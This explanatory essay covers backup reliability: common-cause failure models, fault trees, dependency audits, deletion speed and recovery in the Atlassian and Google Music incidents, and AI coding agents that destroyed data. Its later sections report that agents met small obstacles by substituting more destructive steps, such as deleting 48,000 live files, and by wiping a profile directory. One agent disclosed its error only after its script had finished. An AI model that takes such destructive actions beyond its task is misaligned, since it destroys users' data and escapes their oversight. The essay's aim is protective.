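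Multiplying like this assumes that the backups fail independently, so that finding one of them broken gives no reason to suspect the others. The rule that holds in every case is:

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first and second)

The bar means "given that". Suppose each of the three backups is unusable 5% of the time, but upgrades and changed passwords often break several at once. When the first backup is broken, the second is broken 40% of the time, and when both are broken, the third is broken 80% of the time. The chance of having no usable backup is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.016, or about 1 in 60. Someone who checked each backup's failure record separately would see only the 5% rate and would not see that they fail together.

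At worst, the three always break together, and the chance is 5%, or 400 times the first answer. The true chance can also be lower than the first answer, for instance if staff watch the remaining backups more carefully after one breaks, but shared software, passwords and staff usually make it higher.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem when they tried to calculate the chance that all of a reactor's emergency pumps would fail at once. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components from one cause. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the first guideline on modelling such failures came out in 1975. The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model at about that time, and later wrote a standard guide to the subject with Mosleh and Parry, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability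 Studies* (1988).

The model divides each component's failures into two groups. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines β as the share that comes from common causes, while the remaining 1 − β are the component's own. The model also assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. If each of n backups is unusable a fraction q of the time, the chance that all are unusable is roughly:

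P ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The term βq is the chance that a common cause makes all n backups fail, and the other term is the chance that each fails from a fault of its own. With q = 0.05, β = 0.1 and three backups, the chance that all three fail is 0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051, or 1 in 196. That is about 40 times the chance if the backups failed independently, even though 90% of each backup's faults are its own.

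| Number of backups | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 339 | 1 in 142 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1,610 | 1 in 196 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 1,976 | 1 in 200 |

With β at 0.1, the chance can't fall below βq, which is 1 in 200, however many backups the company adds. A fourth backup that shares the weaknesses of the other three barely reduces the risk. Making the existing three less alike, so that β falls to 0.01, reduces it about eightfold.

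Process-safety engineers commonly use values of β between about 1% and 10% for equipment such as sensors and valves, based on experience with groups of similar devices. A snapshot, a replica and a dump differ much more than three valves do, and many causes would disable two of them and leave the third intact. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* lists more detailed models, such as the alpha model and the Multiple Greek Letter model, which can assign separate probabilities to causes that disable two components, three components and so on. These models need more data, and few companies have enough even to estimate β.

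### Correlated faults in storage systems

*A fresh look at the reliability of long-term digital storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2006) describes the same effect in archives that have to last for decades. In its model, two disks hold the same contents, and the data is lost if the second fails before anyone has repaired the first. A correlation factor, α, shortens the expected time to the second failure once the first has happened. Unlike β, α gets smaller as the disks become more closely linked, and α = 1 means they are independent.

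Baker and colleagues calculated a 0.8% chance of losing the data within 50 years if the disks fail independently and are checked for silent errors three times a year. With α = 0.1, the chance rose to 7.8%. They took the value of 0.1 from earlier work on disk arrays. But they thought α could be as low as two in a million, for example if a bug in the recovery software made the second disk fail soon after the first. Because α could vary this much, the calculation shows how much correlation matters but not how large the risk to a real archive is.

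The paper's list of causes is less dated than its numbers. It includes losing an encryption key that every copy needs, and a human error that affects every copy because the same administrators control them all. The paper also describes a company whose data centre was destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its second centre, across the river, took over correctly, but staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and eventually it could not keep running unattended.

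Ford, Labelle and colleagues (2010) measured the correlation directly at Google. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, they recorded a year of failures in dozens of storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. They counted failures as a burst if each came within two minutes of the one before. About 37% of failures were part of a burst of two or more machines, compared with the 8% expected if failures were unrelated. The largest bursts mostly hit machines in the same racks, where they share switches and power.

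Ford and colleagues then calculated how long, on average, a piece of data would stay available before all its copies were out of service at once. They calculated this from the failures they had observed, and again from the same number of failures occurring independently of one another.

| Copies in one cluster | With correlated failures | If failures were independent | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
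| 2 | 400 years | 1,400 years | 3 times |
| 3 | 19,000 years | 3.7 million years | 200 times |
| 4 | 380,000 years | 7.5 billion years | 20,000 times |
| 5 | 6.6 million years | 25 trillion years | 3.7 million times |

Assuming that copies fail independently produces a larger error with each added copy, because the calculation multiplies by another probability that is too low. The model was only roughly accurate. Its predicted times differed from measured times by factors of about three and five in the two clusters for which the paper compares them, but these errors are still much smaller than a factor of 20,000.

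Correlated failures also changed which improvements were worth making. For one way of spreading data over nine machines, a 10% cut in repair time would reduce unavailability by 19% if failures were independent. With the real failures, a 90% cut reduced it by only 6%. Moving copies apart helped much more. Four copies split between two data centres lasted about 77 times as long as four in one cluster, even when the centres took a day to restore data from each other. But this result assumes that the centres fail independently, which UniSuper's two zones did not.

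These figures describe outages of at least 15 minutes, most of which ended without permanent loss. The causes were crashes, restarts, maintenance and power cuts. The figures don't cover valid deletions, which replicas repeat.

### When the cause of the loss also destroys the backups

The beta-factor calculation assumes that the data is lost for a reason unrelated to the backups, and that the company then finds out whether its backups work. This assumption fits a failed disk but not PocketOS or DataTalks.Club, where the request that deleted the live data also deleted the backups the customer could see.

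Let r be the chance that whatever damages the data also destroys all three backups. If it doesn't, the company still has the ordinary risk that all three were already unusable. The chance of total loss in one incident is then:

P(total loss) = r + (1 − r) × P(all three already unusable)

With r = 0.3 and the earlier result of 0.0051, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0051 ≈ 0.304, or about 30%. (The true figure would be slightly higher, because an actor might destroy two backups when the third is already broken.)

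| Arrangement | Chance of total loss in one incident |
|---|---|
| Three backups, each unusable 5% of the time | 30.4% |
| The same three, each unusable only 1% of the time | 30.1% |
| A fourth backup that the actor destroys along with the others | 30.4% |
| The original three, with r halved to 0.15 | 15.4% |
| The original three, plus a fourth outside the actor's reach, unusable 5% of the time | 1.5% |
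| The same, but with the fourth unusable only 1% of the time | 0.3% |

Cutting each backup's fault rate from 5% to 1% would take a lot of testing and barely change the chance of losing everything. Testing helps only when the actor leaves the backups alone, and the company was already fairly safe then. Adding a fourth backup that the actor can't reach cuts the risk to a twentieth, because the company then loses everything only if that copy is also broken. Testing this fourth copy is worthwhile, since raising its reliability from 95% to 99% cuts the remaining risk by another factor of five.

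The 1.5% figure assumes that the fourth backup fails independently of the other three and of the actor. If there is a 1% chance that the actor finds a way to destroy all four, the total rises to about 2.5%. If that chance is 5%, the total is about 6.3%, and most of the risk comes from the supposedly isolated copy not being isolated. The chance of an upgrade breaking all four backups together would also raise the total.

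These chances are all per incident. A company that expects one incident every ten years has roughly a 3% chance of total loss each year with the three original backups, and about a 0.15% chance after adding the fourth.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A *fault tree* shows why one event reaches several copies, which the value of r does not. The outcome to avoid, here the loss of the database and every copy, is at the top. The events that lead to it are below, joined by *gates*. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

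The small company from the earlier examples has a database, a replica, nightly snapshots and off-site dumps in a separate backup account. (Leave aside the monthly disk in the safe.) Six basic events can damage them:

- A: a program deletes everything that the administrator's key can reach
- C: a bad command inside the database drops its tables
- D: the database's own disk fails
- S: the snapshots have a silent fault
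- R: the replica is out of service
- O: the off-site dumps have a silent fault

| Part of the system | Events that make it useless |
|---|---|
| Database | A, C or D |
| Snapshots | A or S |
| Replica | A, C or R |
| Off-site dumps | A or O |

Event A reaches the off-site dumps because the backup account's key is still in the main account. The replica repeats the bad command, C.

A *cut set* is a set of events that together cause total loss. It is *minimal* if removing any one event from it would save something. The company can find the minimal cut sets as follows:

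1. Total loss requires something from every row of the table: (A or C or D) and (A or S) and (A or C or R) and (A or O).
2. A appears in every bracket, so A alone is enough. The cut set is {A}.
3. Without A, the brackets for the snapshots and the dumps can come true only through S and O, so both must happen.
4. The database and the replica are left. C ruins both, which gives {C, S, O}.
5. Without C, the disk must fail while the replica is out of service, which gives {D, R, S, O}.

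A set such as {A, S} also causes total loss, but it isn't minimal, because A would have done so anyway.

This company keeps its data in four places but still has a single point of failure. Suppose the chance of A in a given year is 1%, of C 5% and of D 2%, and that the snapshots, replica and dumps are each unusable 5% of the time. If the six events are independent, the probability is 1% for {A}, 0.0125% for {C, S, O} and 0.00025% for {D, R, S, O}. The single key therefore accounts for nearly 99% of the total chance of losing the data and backups together.

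If the company moves the backup account's key somewhere the administrator's key doesn't give access to, event A no longer affects the dumps. {A} then becomes {A, O}, which has a probability of 0.05%, and the yearly chance of total loss falls from about 1% to 0.06%.

The tree can also include common causes. In the method that PTC describes, each fault becomes an OR gate that joins the component's own fault to the shared ones. For example, suppose a bad upgrade, U, breaks both the snapshots and the dumps. S then becomes "S or U" and O becomes "O or U", which creates a new minimal cut set, {C, U}. If the upgrade causes a tenth of the faults in each, {C, U} has a probability of 0.025%, at least double that of {C, S, O}, so a tree without U would omit the more likely cut set.

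### INDaaS

A person can work through six events by hand, but a large cloud service may depend on thousands of switches, servers and software packages. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, built a prototype called INDaaS that does the work automatically, before a failure happens. An audit takes five steps:

1. The customer lists the servers or services that should be able to replace one another, and the main programs they run.
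2. Existing tools collect the dependencies. One watches network traffic to find the routers each server relies on, another lists the server's hardware, and a third lists the software packages each program needs.
3. INDaaS builds a fault tree from the top down. It joins the servers with an AND gate, and joins each server's network, hardware and software with an OR gate.
4. It searches the tree for cut sets.
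5. It ranks them, either by size, with the smallest first, or by probability if the customer can supply failure rates.

INDaaS has two ways to search for cut sets. The exact method works up from the basic events. At an OR gate it collects the cut sets of every branch, and at an AND gate it combines one set from each branch in every possible way. It then discards any set that contains a smaller one. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, and Zhai and colleagues reported that the search took about 40 hours for a network of 30,528 devices.

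The faster method is random sampling. In each round, INDaaS simulates a coin toss for every basic event to decide whether it has failed, then works out whether those failures would make the whole system fail. If so, it records the failed events as a cut set. A million or more rounds find most of the important sets, though some sets include events that made no difference to whether the system failed. On the same large network, sampling found about 90% of the sets in three hours.

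Missing a tenth of the sets could be serious if one of them is a single point of failure, but single points of failure are the easiest to find without sampling. An auditor can mark one item at a time as failed and check whether everything is lost. For a company with 30 items on its list, this takes 30 checks, and testing every pair takes another 435.

In one trial, the researchers used the layout of a real data centre to look for two racks that could safely hold two copies of a service. Only 27 of the 190 possible pairs had no unexpected shared dependency, so someone choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking a good pair.

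In another trial, the researchers stored data on two virtual machines in a small cloud they had built, so that one could replace the other. INDaaS reported that both were running on the same physical server, which put them in a single failure domain. OpenStack, the software that managed the cloud, had placed them there automatically. It chose at random among the least busy servers, without ensuring that the two copies were on different ones.

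INDaaS can also compare cloud providers that won't disclose what they depend on. Each provider encrypts its list of dependencies so that the providers can count the shared items without learning what those items are. The score is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across all the lists. If cloud A uses one internet provider and power sources 1 and 2, and cloud B uses a different internet provider and the same power sources, they share two items out of four and score 0.5. A score of 0 means the lists have no items in common.

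That score is useful for choosing between providers, but it gives every item the same weight. Two clouds could share one item in a thousand, score 0.001, and still fail together if that item is the service that checks users' passwords. For backups, the list of cut sets is much more informative than the score.

The audit's accuracy depends on the lists of dependencies. The tools miss dependencies that appear only through software bugs, and the prototype had no systematic way of finding shared power supplies. A provider could also leave items out to look more independent. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that INDaaS can't detect risks introduced by updates after the audit, and proposes a system called CloudCanary that repeats the check at each important change.

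INDaaS has a larger gap when applied to the accidents at PocketOS and Code Spaces. It collects data on networks, hardware and software, but not on who may delete what, so it would miss a key that can delete two otherwise separate databases. The company could add keys to the tree, as the example with event A does, but it would first have to work out what each credential can reach and then enter that as another kind of dependency.

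### Why β and r are hard to estimate for credentials and AI agents

Nuclear engineers estimate common-cause failures from pooled records of the same kinds of equipment. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, for example, uses events from 1997 to 2015. There are no records as good as these for backups. Baker and colleagues had heard rumours of large, professionally run archives losing every copy of some data through administrators' mistakes, but the organisations were unwilling to say so publicly. Few incidents with AI agents have been published, and people are more likely to write about the spectacular ones.

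Better records would help less here than they do for pumps. A pump's design stays the same for years, so its past failures help predict future ones. But a company's exposure can change in a minute, as the small company's did when someone pasted the administrator's key into the pipeline's settings. An average over many companies would not describe that company's risk before or after the change.

AI agents make this chance harder to estimate. The same agent with the same permissions may stop at an error in one folder and use a forgotten access token it finds in another. Companies also replace the model behind an agent every few months, and a record of how the old model behaved may not apply to the new one. Finally, an agent's reason for deleting the data can also be a reason for deleting the backups, and a diagram of keys and servers would not show this shared cause. For example, an agent clearing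 out what it takes to be duplicates may also delete old snapshots because they look like duplicates.

The value of r depends on whether the actor could destroy the backups and whether it would. A company can answer the first question by checking the actor's credentials, but any number for the second is close to a guess. If none of the credentials the actor can get would let it delete a copy, its behaviour matters much less, though there is always some chance that the company has overlooked a route.

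Several decisions don't need an accurate value of r. In the example with three backups, adding an isolated fourth copy cuts the chance of total loss to a twentieth of what it was, whether r is 5% or 80%, as long as the copy is independent. The comparison between isolation and testing is almost as insensitive to r, because the actor's reach contributes more to the risk than ordinary faults do whenever r is above about 0.5%. Few companies whose backups are all controlled by one administrator's key could confidently claim a lower figure.

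A company can also calculate how large r must be for a precaution to pay for itself. Suppose losing everything would cost $2 million, a serious deletion happens once in 20 years, and an isolated copy costs $3,000 a year. The copy is worth buying if r is above about 3%, so people who disagree about whether r is 10% or 60% would make the same choice. If the copy cost $50,000 a year, the threshold would be about 50%, and they would have to settle the disagreement first.

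## What the speed of an automated actor changes

Fault trees and cut sets leave out time. Staff may be ready to stop a harmful deletion immediately, but that helps only if the deletion is still running or reversible when they find out.

### Damage per second

Suppose a program destroys data at a steady speed v, and someone needs a time t to notice and stop it. If the program will delete an amount N when nobody interferes, then:

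damage ≈ v × t, up to a maximum of N

A program that deletes N files at a rate of v files per second finishes in N/v seconds, and a response that takes longer than that saves none of them. If the deletion takes two minutes, cutting the response time from an hour to ten minutes makes no difference.

The engineer who wiped GitLab's main database in 2017 noticed after a second or two, according to GitLab's first account. Few people could react faster, but about 98.5% of the data was already gone. Deletion is fast because the computer removes a file's entry and marks its space as free without touching the contents. To restore the data, GitLab had to copy every byte back from disks that, according to its postmortem, were limited to about 60 megabits per second. The copy therefore took 18 hours, more than 10,000 times as long as the deletion.

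### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer. The developer had asked it to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs. The agent had already finished ten repair jobs without trouble and had instructions to leave the original files alone, according to Internetua's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026).

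*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the project's existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the working project and deleted the files there.

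The log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds, about 540 a second. Only 7,332 of those files belonged to the old mirror. If the developer had needed a minute to notice and stop the script, more than half the files would have been gone. The agent didn't tell the developer that it had broken something until after the script had finished.

No outlet has reported that the developer got the files back. The script also damaged `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of missing files, but it no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. Reddit users suggested undelete programs and Windows shadow copies, a kind of snapshot, but it isn't clear whether the developer tried either. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls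 the file history unrecoverable.

All of this comes from one person's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale and that the Reddit post has since disappeared.

Recovery programs may not help much on a modern disk. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site and the only source for this case, describes another loss in which a script started by Claude Code deleted files for four minutes. The computer sent its solid-state disk a list of free blocks, and the disk erased them. Recovery programs could still list the file names but found only zeros in place of their contents.

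### Noticing in time

Since nobody can react within seconds, many systems add a waiting period W between a deletion and the permanent loss of the data. The wait helps only if someone notices before it ends. If staff have the same chance of noticing in every hour, and take a time m on average, the chance that they notice in time is:

P(in time) = 1 − e^(−W/m)

With m = 12 hours, half of accidents are discovered within about eight hours, but one in seven takes more than a day to discover.

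| Waiting period | m = 2 hours | m = 12 hours | m = 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 hours, the delay on GitLab's replica | 98% | 49% | 3% |
| 24 hours | Over 99.9% | 86% | 10% |
| 48 hours | Over 99.9% | 98% | 18% |
| 30 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The row for no waiting period treats the deletion as instantaneous. If the deletion takes time, the same formula gives the chance that someone notices before it finishes. With m at 12 hours, that chance is about 1 in 420 for a deletion lasting 103 seconds. A 48-hour wait raises that chance to 98%, even if no one reacts faster.

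The formula understates the risk for companies that close for the weekend. If a script deletes a database at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks until 09:00 on Monday, a 48-hour wait is certain to fail because 63 hours have passed. The wait has to be longer than the longest period when nobody is looking plus the time needed to find the cause and cancel the deletion.

An average can also hide two different kinds of accident. Suppose staff notice 90% of accidents after an average of two hours, because the application stops working, and the other 10% after an average of ten days, because only a few old records are missing. The overall mean is about 26 hours. Putting that mean into the formula suggests that extending the wait from 48 to 96 hours would raise the chance of noticing in time from 84% to 98%. Calculating the two kinds separately gives 92% and 93%, because nearly all the failures are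 accidents of the second kind, and waiting two more days catches few more of them.

### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian sells Jira and Confluence, web tools that companies use to track work and write documents. Each customer has one or more sites, which hold its products, users and settings. On 5 April 2022 a maintenance script took 23 minutes to delete 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, and some customers waited 14 days to get theirs back.

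According to Atlassian's review of the incident (2022), the script was meant to remove an outdated add-on called Insight, but the team that requested the removal supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the add-on. Atlassian's deletion interface accepted either kind and deleted the matching site or add-on without showing a warning.

Three checks had failed to catch the mistake. Reviewers looked at which interface the script called and how, but not at the identifiers. A test in staging couldn't reveal the problem because those identifiers didn't exist there. Staff also ran the script on 30 live sites first, and it worked correctly because someone had collected their identifiers before the mix-up.

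The script started at 07:38 UTC, and the first customer complained at 07:46. By then the script had deleted about 300 sites, at roughly 38 a minute. Someone who understood the complaint at once could have saved more than 500 sites. But Atlassian's monitoring had raised no alarm, because the script used the standard deletion process. The script finished at 08:01, and staff didn't connect it to the complaint until 08:53.

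Atlassian kept backups for 30 days, could restore a database to any moment in that period, and tested restores continuously. No customer permanently lost more than five minutes of data. But its staff had practised restoring a single site or moving every customer to a new environment. In this incident, they had to restore hundreds of sites to databases that other customers were still using, which meant extracting each site's records from the backups separately.

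Staff first created a new site for each deleted one and loaded the old data into it. Each new site had a new identifier, so staff had to replace the old one wherever other systems, including other companies' apps, had stored it. The method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch of sites, and at that pace the whole recovery would have taken three weeks. On 9 April staff proposed recreating the deleted records under their old identifiers instead, which removed over half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours per batch. They restored 771 of the 883 sites this way between 14 and 17 April.

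The script had also deleted site addresses and administrators' contact details. Most affected customers could not use the normal support form, which required a valid site address, and Atlassian had no reliable list of people to contact. More than 450 support engineers helped check the restored sites by hand.

The script had needed only one request per site, all of the same kind. The restore needed dozens of different steps per site, and many depended on earlier ones. A company that has timed the restore of one customer therefore can't assume it knows how long 900 would take.

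### Google Music, 2012

Google Music stored people's music collections so that they could play them on any device. In early 2012, a program there deleted several hundred thousand tracks by mistake, and nobody noticed for a month. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes the incident.

The program was a pipeline that removed tracks after users deleted them, as Google's privacy policy required. Engineers had redesigned it to work faster, and the new version first ran on 6 February. Its first stage removed only metadata, the records that describe each track. Nothing looked wrong, so the engineers let the second stage delete the audio.

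On 6 March a user complained that the player was skipping tracks that used to work. The next day an engineer found that one track's record no longer pointed to its audio because the pipeline had removed the link. A count on 8 March put the damage at about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users. Much of this damage happened quickly, since the first run alone had removed hundreds of thousands. People were slow to notice because a missing track is invisible until its owner tries to play it, and affected users had lost fewer than 30 tracks on average.

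The cause was a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Such pipelines often work on temporary copies of the data, and a later stage may depend on an earlier one having finished hours before. As Google Music grew, the earlier stages took longer, and for some tracks they no longer finished early enough. The pipeline still handled most tracks correctly, so it would probably have passed a short test.

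Google found 436,223 of the tracks on backup tapes at an outside storage site. Retrieving them took 5,475 restore jobs. Someone typing one command a minute would have needed more than three days to request the jobs, so the engineers wrote a program to do it. Trucks brought the tapes, but a contractor left out 1,862 of them and another 17 were faulty. Users had these tracks back on 13 March.

The pipeline had deleted the other 161,000 or so tracks before any backup ran. Most had come from Google's own store, which still had the originals. For tracks that users had uploaded, Google had its software on their computers upload the files again, which took more than a week. The last copies of some recordings were therefore on users' computers, which the pipeline could not reach and Google had not planned to use as backups.

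### Damage that outlasts the backups

Google distinguishes "big bang" data losses from "creeping" ones, such as ten rows deleted every minute for weeks. A review of 19 data recoveries at the company found that the hardest involved small-scale damage discovered weeks or months after the faulty release.

Suppose a script deletes ten rows a minute, and the company keeps a backup from each of the last 30 nights. Someone notices after 35 days, when 504,000 rows are missing. The oldest backup dates from five days after the script started, so the 72,000 rows deleted before then are in no backup. Each further day of delay leaves another 14,400 rows without a backup.

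Most of the other rows can be recovered, but no single backup has the latest version of them all. Staff have to find the last copy of each row from before its deletion and merge these copies with everything users have added since, which is much harder than loading one backup into an empty database.

The formula for waiting periods also applies to backups, if W is how long the company keeps them. If detection takes 30 days on average, keeping backups for 30 days leaves a complete clean copy in only 63% of cases, and keeping them for 60 days does so in 86%. Google reports that most account hijackings and data integrity problems are discovered within 60 days, but quite a few may take longer.

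One remedy is to keep one backup a month for a year, which adds only a dozen copies. In the example, this would save all of the 72,000 rows that existed when the company made the last monthly copy before the fault. Another remedy is to check for damage automatically. Gmail runs programs, most of them daily, that compare its stored records with one another, and its engineers expect to find inconsistencies within 24 hours. These checks use a significant part of Gmail's computing capacity, and Google concedes that most small teams lack the resources to build such a system.

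### Limiting the rate of deletion

A *rate limit* caps v, the speed in the damage formula. Suppose Atlassian's interface had allowed only ten site deletions an hour.

With fewer customers affected, the first complaint would have come later. When it actually came, at 07:46, about 300 sites had been down for an average of four minutes each, or roughly 1,200 minutes in total. If customers complain after the same total downtime, the first complaint under the limit would have come about two hours after the start, when 20 sites had been down for an average of an hour each. Atlassian took another 67 minutes to trace the cause, and in that time the script would have deleted 11 more sites, for a total of about 31 instead of 883. The assumption about complaints is crude, but even if the first one had taken a whole day, the script would have deleted only about 250 sites.

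A limit on the number of requests doesn't help when a single request can destroy the data, as one did at PocketOS. The limit has to apply to how much is deleted, measured in rows, gigabytes or customers. Such a limit also slows legitimate work. Google Music's pipeline had to delete tracks quickly to meet privacy requirements, and a strict limit would have left it with a growing backlog.

An automatic stop can allow for this by comparing the size of a deletion with the size expected. The old mirror in the 48,000-file case contained 7,332 files. A script that counted them first and paused at 8,000 deletions would have stopped after about 15 seconds. The 8,000 might have included some live files, but over 47,000 files would have survived.

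Google recommends an alarm that triggers when the total deletion rate across all users reaches an extreme level, such as ten times the 95th percentile (the rate that the service stays below 95% of the time). Its engineers had often resisted such alarms because individual users' deletions vary so much, but the total varies far less. Staff would have had to act within minutes of an alarm to stop Atlassian's script in time, so the alarm should also pause the deletion.

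Another approach is to release a change to a small group first, which engineers call *canarying*. Google's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* applies it to batch jobs, together with validation steps and defined target populations. One of its examples is a job that removes files from Google Drive's trash after 30 days. Atlassian's trial on 30 sites tested the script but not the list of identifiers for the full run. To work as a canary, the trial would have needed to take its sites from that list.

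After the incident, Atlassian blocked bulk deletions of sites and decided to test new deletion procedures on its own sites before rolling them out to customers in stages. In a progress update that November, it reported that it had also reduced the number of services that can carry out deletions.

### Scripts and AI agents

Speed alone doesn't make AI agents a new problem. Atlassian's script and Google Music's pipeline deleted data without an agent, and NotPetya crossed Maersk's network in minutes. An agent is often slower than a script, because the model has to generate each command before it runs. At PocketOS, the speed of the deletion depended on the provider, Railway. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's interface treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a deployment pipeline.

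Agents do shorten the time before a deletion. Atlassian's script existed for some time before the deletion, and staff reviewed it, tested it in staging and tried it on 30 sites. All three checks missed the fault, but each gave someone a chance to find it. In the 48,000-file case, the agent wrote a deletion script and ran it on a live machine in the same job, so the developer saw the result before the code. A person in a hurry might do the same, but would have to write the script first. Few people would do that to get around a small obstacle.

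The worst incidents with agents began with small obstacles: a password mismatch at PocketOS, trouble deleting duplicates at DataTalks.Club, and a folder that a script couldn't update in the 48,000-file case. Each time, the agent replaced the blocked step with a more destructive one. An agent that hits a rate limit in one tool may also look for another tool without one, so the provider has to enforce the limit on every route and prevent the agent from changing it.

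Abdelwahab also claims that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. He gives no figures, and the evidence is mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that fits the claim, since it wiped the directory while trying to undo an earlier error. But the agent in the 48,000-file case reported its mistake and told the developer to stop. In the four-minute deletion that The CyberSec Guru describes, the agent noticed files vanishing and tried to kill the script, but safeguards blocked its commands. People don't always stop either. Knight Capital's staff spread a fault to seven more servers while looking for its cause.

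Agents are less predictable than scripts, but this too is a difference of degree. Engineers can usually reproduce a script's fault by running the script again with the same data, which is much harder with an agent. Faults caused by race conditions have always been hard to reproduce, even in scripts, and Google's engineers followed a false lead before they found their race condition.

### Whether agents can repair damage faster

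The same tools can also speed up recovery. In *Some things are never truly lost*, Saidi (2026) describes accidentally deleting a Git branch (a separate line of work) that held two weeks of changes. He had already started redoing the work when he asked Claude Code for help. It found the changes in the *reflog*, Git's local record of where each branch has pointed.

dextermiguel (2026) lost a small program for editing a website. OpenAI's coding agent Codex rebuilt it almost completely by replaying edits from archived conversations, in minutes instead of the hours or days that dextermiguel would have expected to spend.

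Two successes are too few to show how often an agent can recover the data. In both, the data still existed and the agent found it quickly. The developer in the 48,000-file case couldn't recover files the way Saidi did, because the script had also destroyed the stored history that Saidi's recovery relied on. An agent couldn't have helped GitLab much either, since GitLab spent the 18 hours copying data from slow disks. An agent might have helped Atlassian more, because much of its delay came from working out the steps and writing programs to carry them out.

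An agent needs access to the remaining copies to repair damage, but the repair can destroy more data, as the profile-directory case shows. It is safer to give the agent read-only access to the surviving copy and have it restore to a new location.

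## Undo and checkpoints inside AI agent tools

An AI coding agent runs inside an *agent harness*, a program that carries out the model's requests to edit files or run commands. Many harnesses save copies of files as the agent works so the user can undo its changes. These copies work well for reversing a bad edit, but they usually cover only part of what the agent can change, and they are often stored where the agent can delete them.

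### What a checkpoint contains

A *checkpoint* is a saved point in the agent's work that the user can return to. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* explains the process for agents built on Claude Code:

1. The user sends a prompt, which marks a new checkpoint.
2. Before one of the harness's file-editing tools changes a file, the harness saves the old contents.
3. If the user later returns to that checkpoint, the harness puts the old contents back and deletes any files the agent has created since.

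In Claude Code, the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a checkpoint.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, saves the whole project instead of single files. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, each checkpoint contains a snapshot of the project, the conversation so far, and the edit the agent was about to make. The snapshot goes into a "shadow" Git repository, separate from the project's own. After a restore, Gemini CLI proposes the same edit again, and the user can accept, change or ignore it. The feature is off by default.

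### Changes that undo misses

Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover changes the agent makes through shell commands, such as deleting a file with `rm` or moving one with `mv`. They also don't cover most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't revert the contents of files that are links to another location.

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, saves the affected files in a checkpoint before each request to an agent. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to outside services.

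Suppose an agent edits an application's settings file, runs a shell command that deletes a folder of customer uploads, and then renames a column in a remote database. Undo in Claude Code would restore only the settings file. The old settings might then refer to a column that no longer exists, much as a software rollback can leave an old program with new data.

The agents at PocketOS, at DataTalks.Club and in the 48,000-file case all destroyed data through commands, scripts or requests to a provider. An undo function that tracks only changes made with the harness's own editing tools would not have restored any of that data.

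Other harnesses differ in what they save. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a snapshot of the project after every edit and every command, so the snapshots include changes that shell commands make to project files. Cline says the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", which is too optimistic for an agent that can also reach a database or a cloud account. Kiro doesn't track files outside the working directory. Tabnine makes no checkpoints when the user lets the agent run tools without approval, which is when users supervise it least.

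Size limits can also prevent undo in the accidents that most need it. GitHub says its Copilot CLI doesn't record changes to files over 10 megabytes. If more than 500 files change in one turn, it records none of that turn's file changes.

### Where the copies are

A project's `.git` folder is normally inside the project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps its file copies in `.claude`, a folder in the user's home directory. Gemini CLI's shadow repository is also in the home directory.

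| Copy | Agent deletes the project folder | Agent deletes the home directory |
|---|---|---|
| The project's Git history | Lost | Lost, if the project is in there |
| Claude Code's file copies | Survive, but cover only files the agent had edited | Lost |
| Gemini CLI's shadow repository | Survives, if the user had switched it on | Lost |
| Git repository on a remote server | Survives | Survives |

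An agent running under the user's own login can delete any of the first three without another credential. It could also delete them unintentionally while doing another task. To free disk space, for example, an agent could reasonably choose `claude purge`, which deletes a project's saved conversations and file copies. The command normally asks for confirmation, but a script can skip that step.

The remote repository protects only work committed and uploaded before the accident. An agent that can use the login stored on the computer can also delete the repository or overwrite its history, if that login has permission to do so.

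### What users report

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of how recovery works in real use. The survey covers 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes for long-running agents, and 12 research prototypes. It grades each on eight mechanisms, including resuming from a checkpoint, rollback, human approval and logs. Two AI models graded the evidence separately, and Hapuarachchi checked every final grade.

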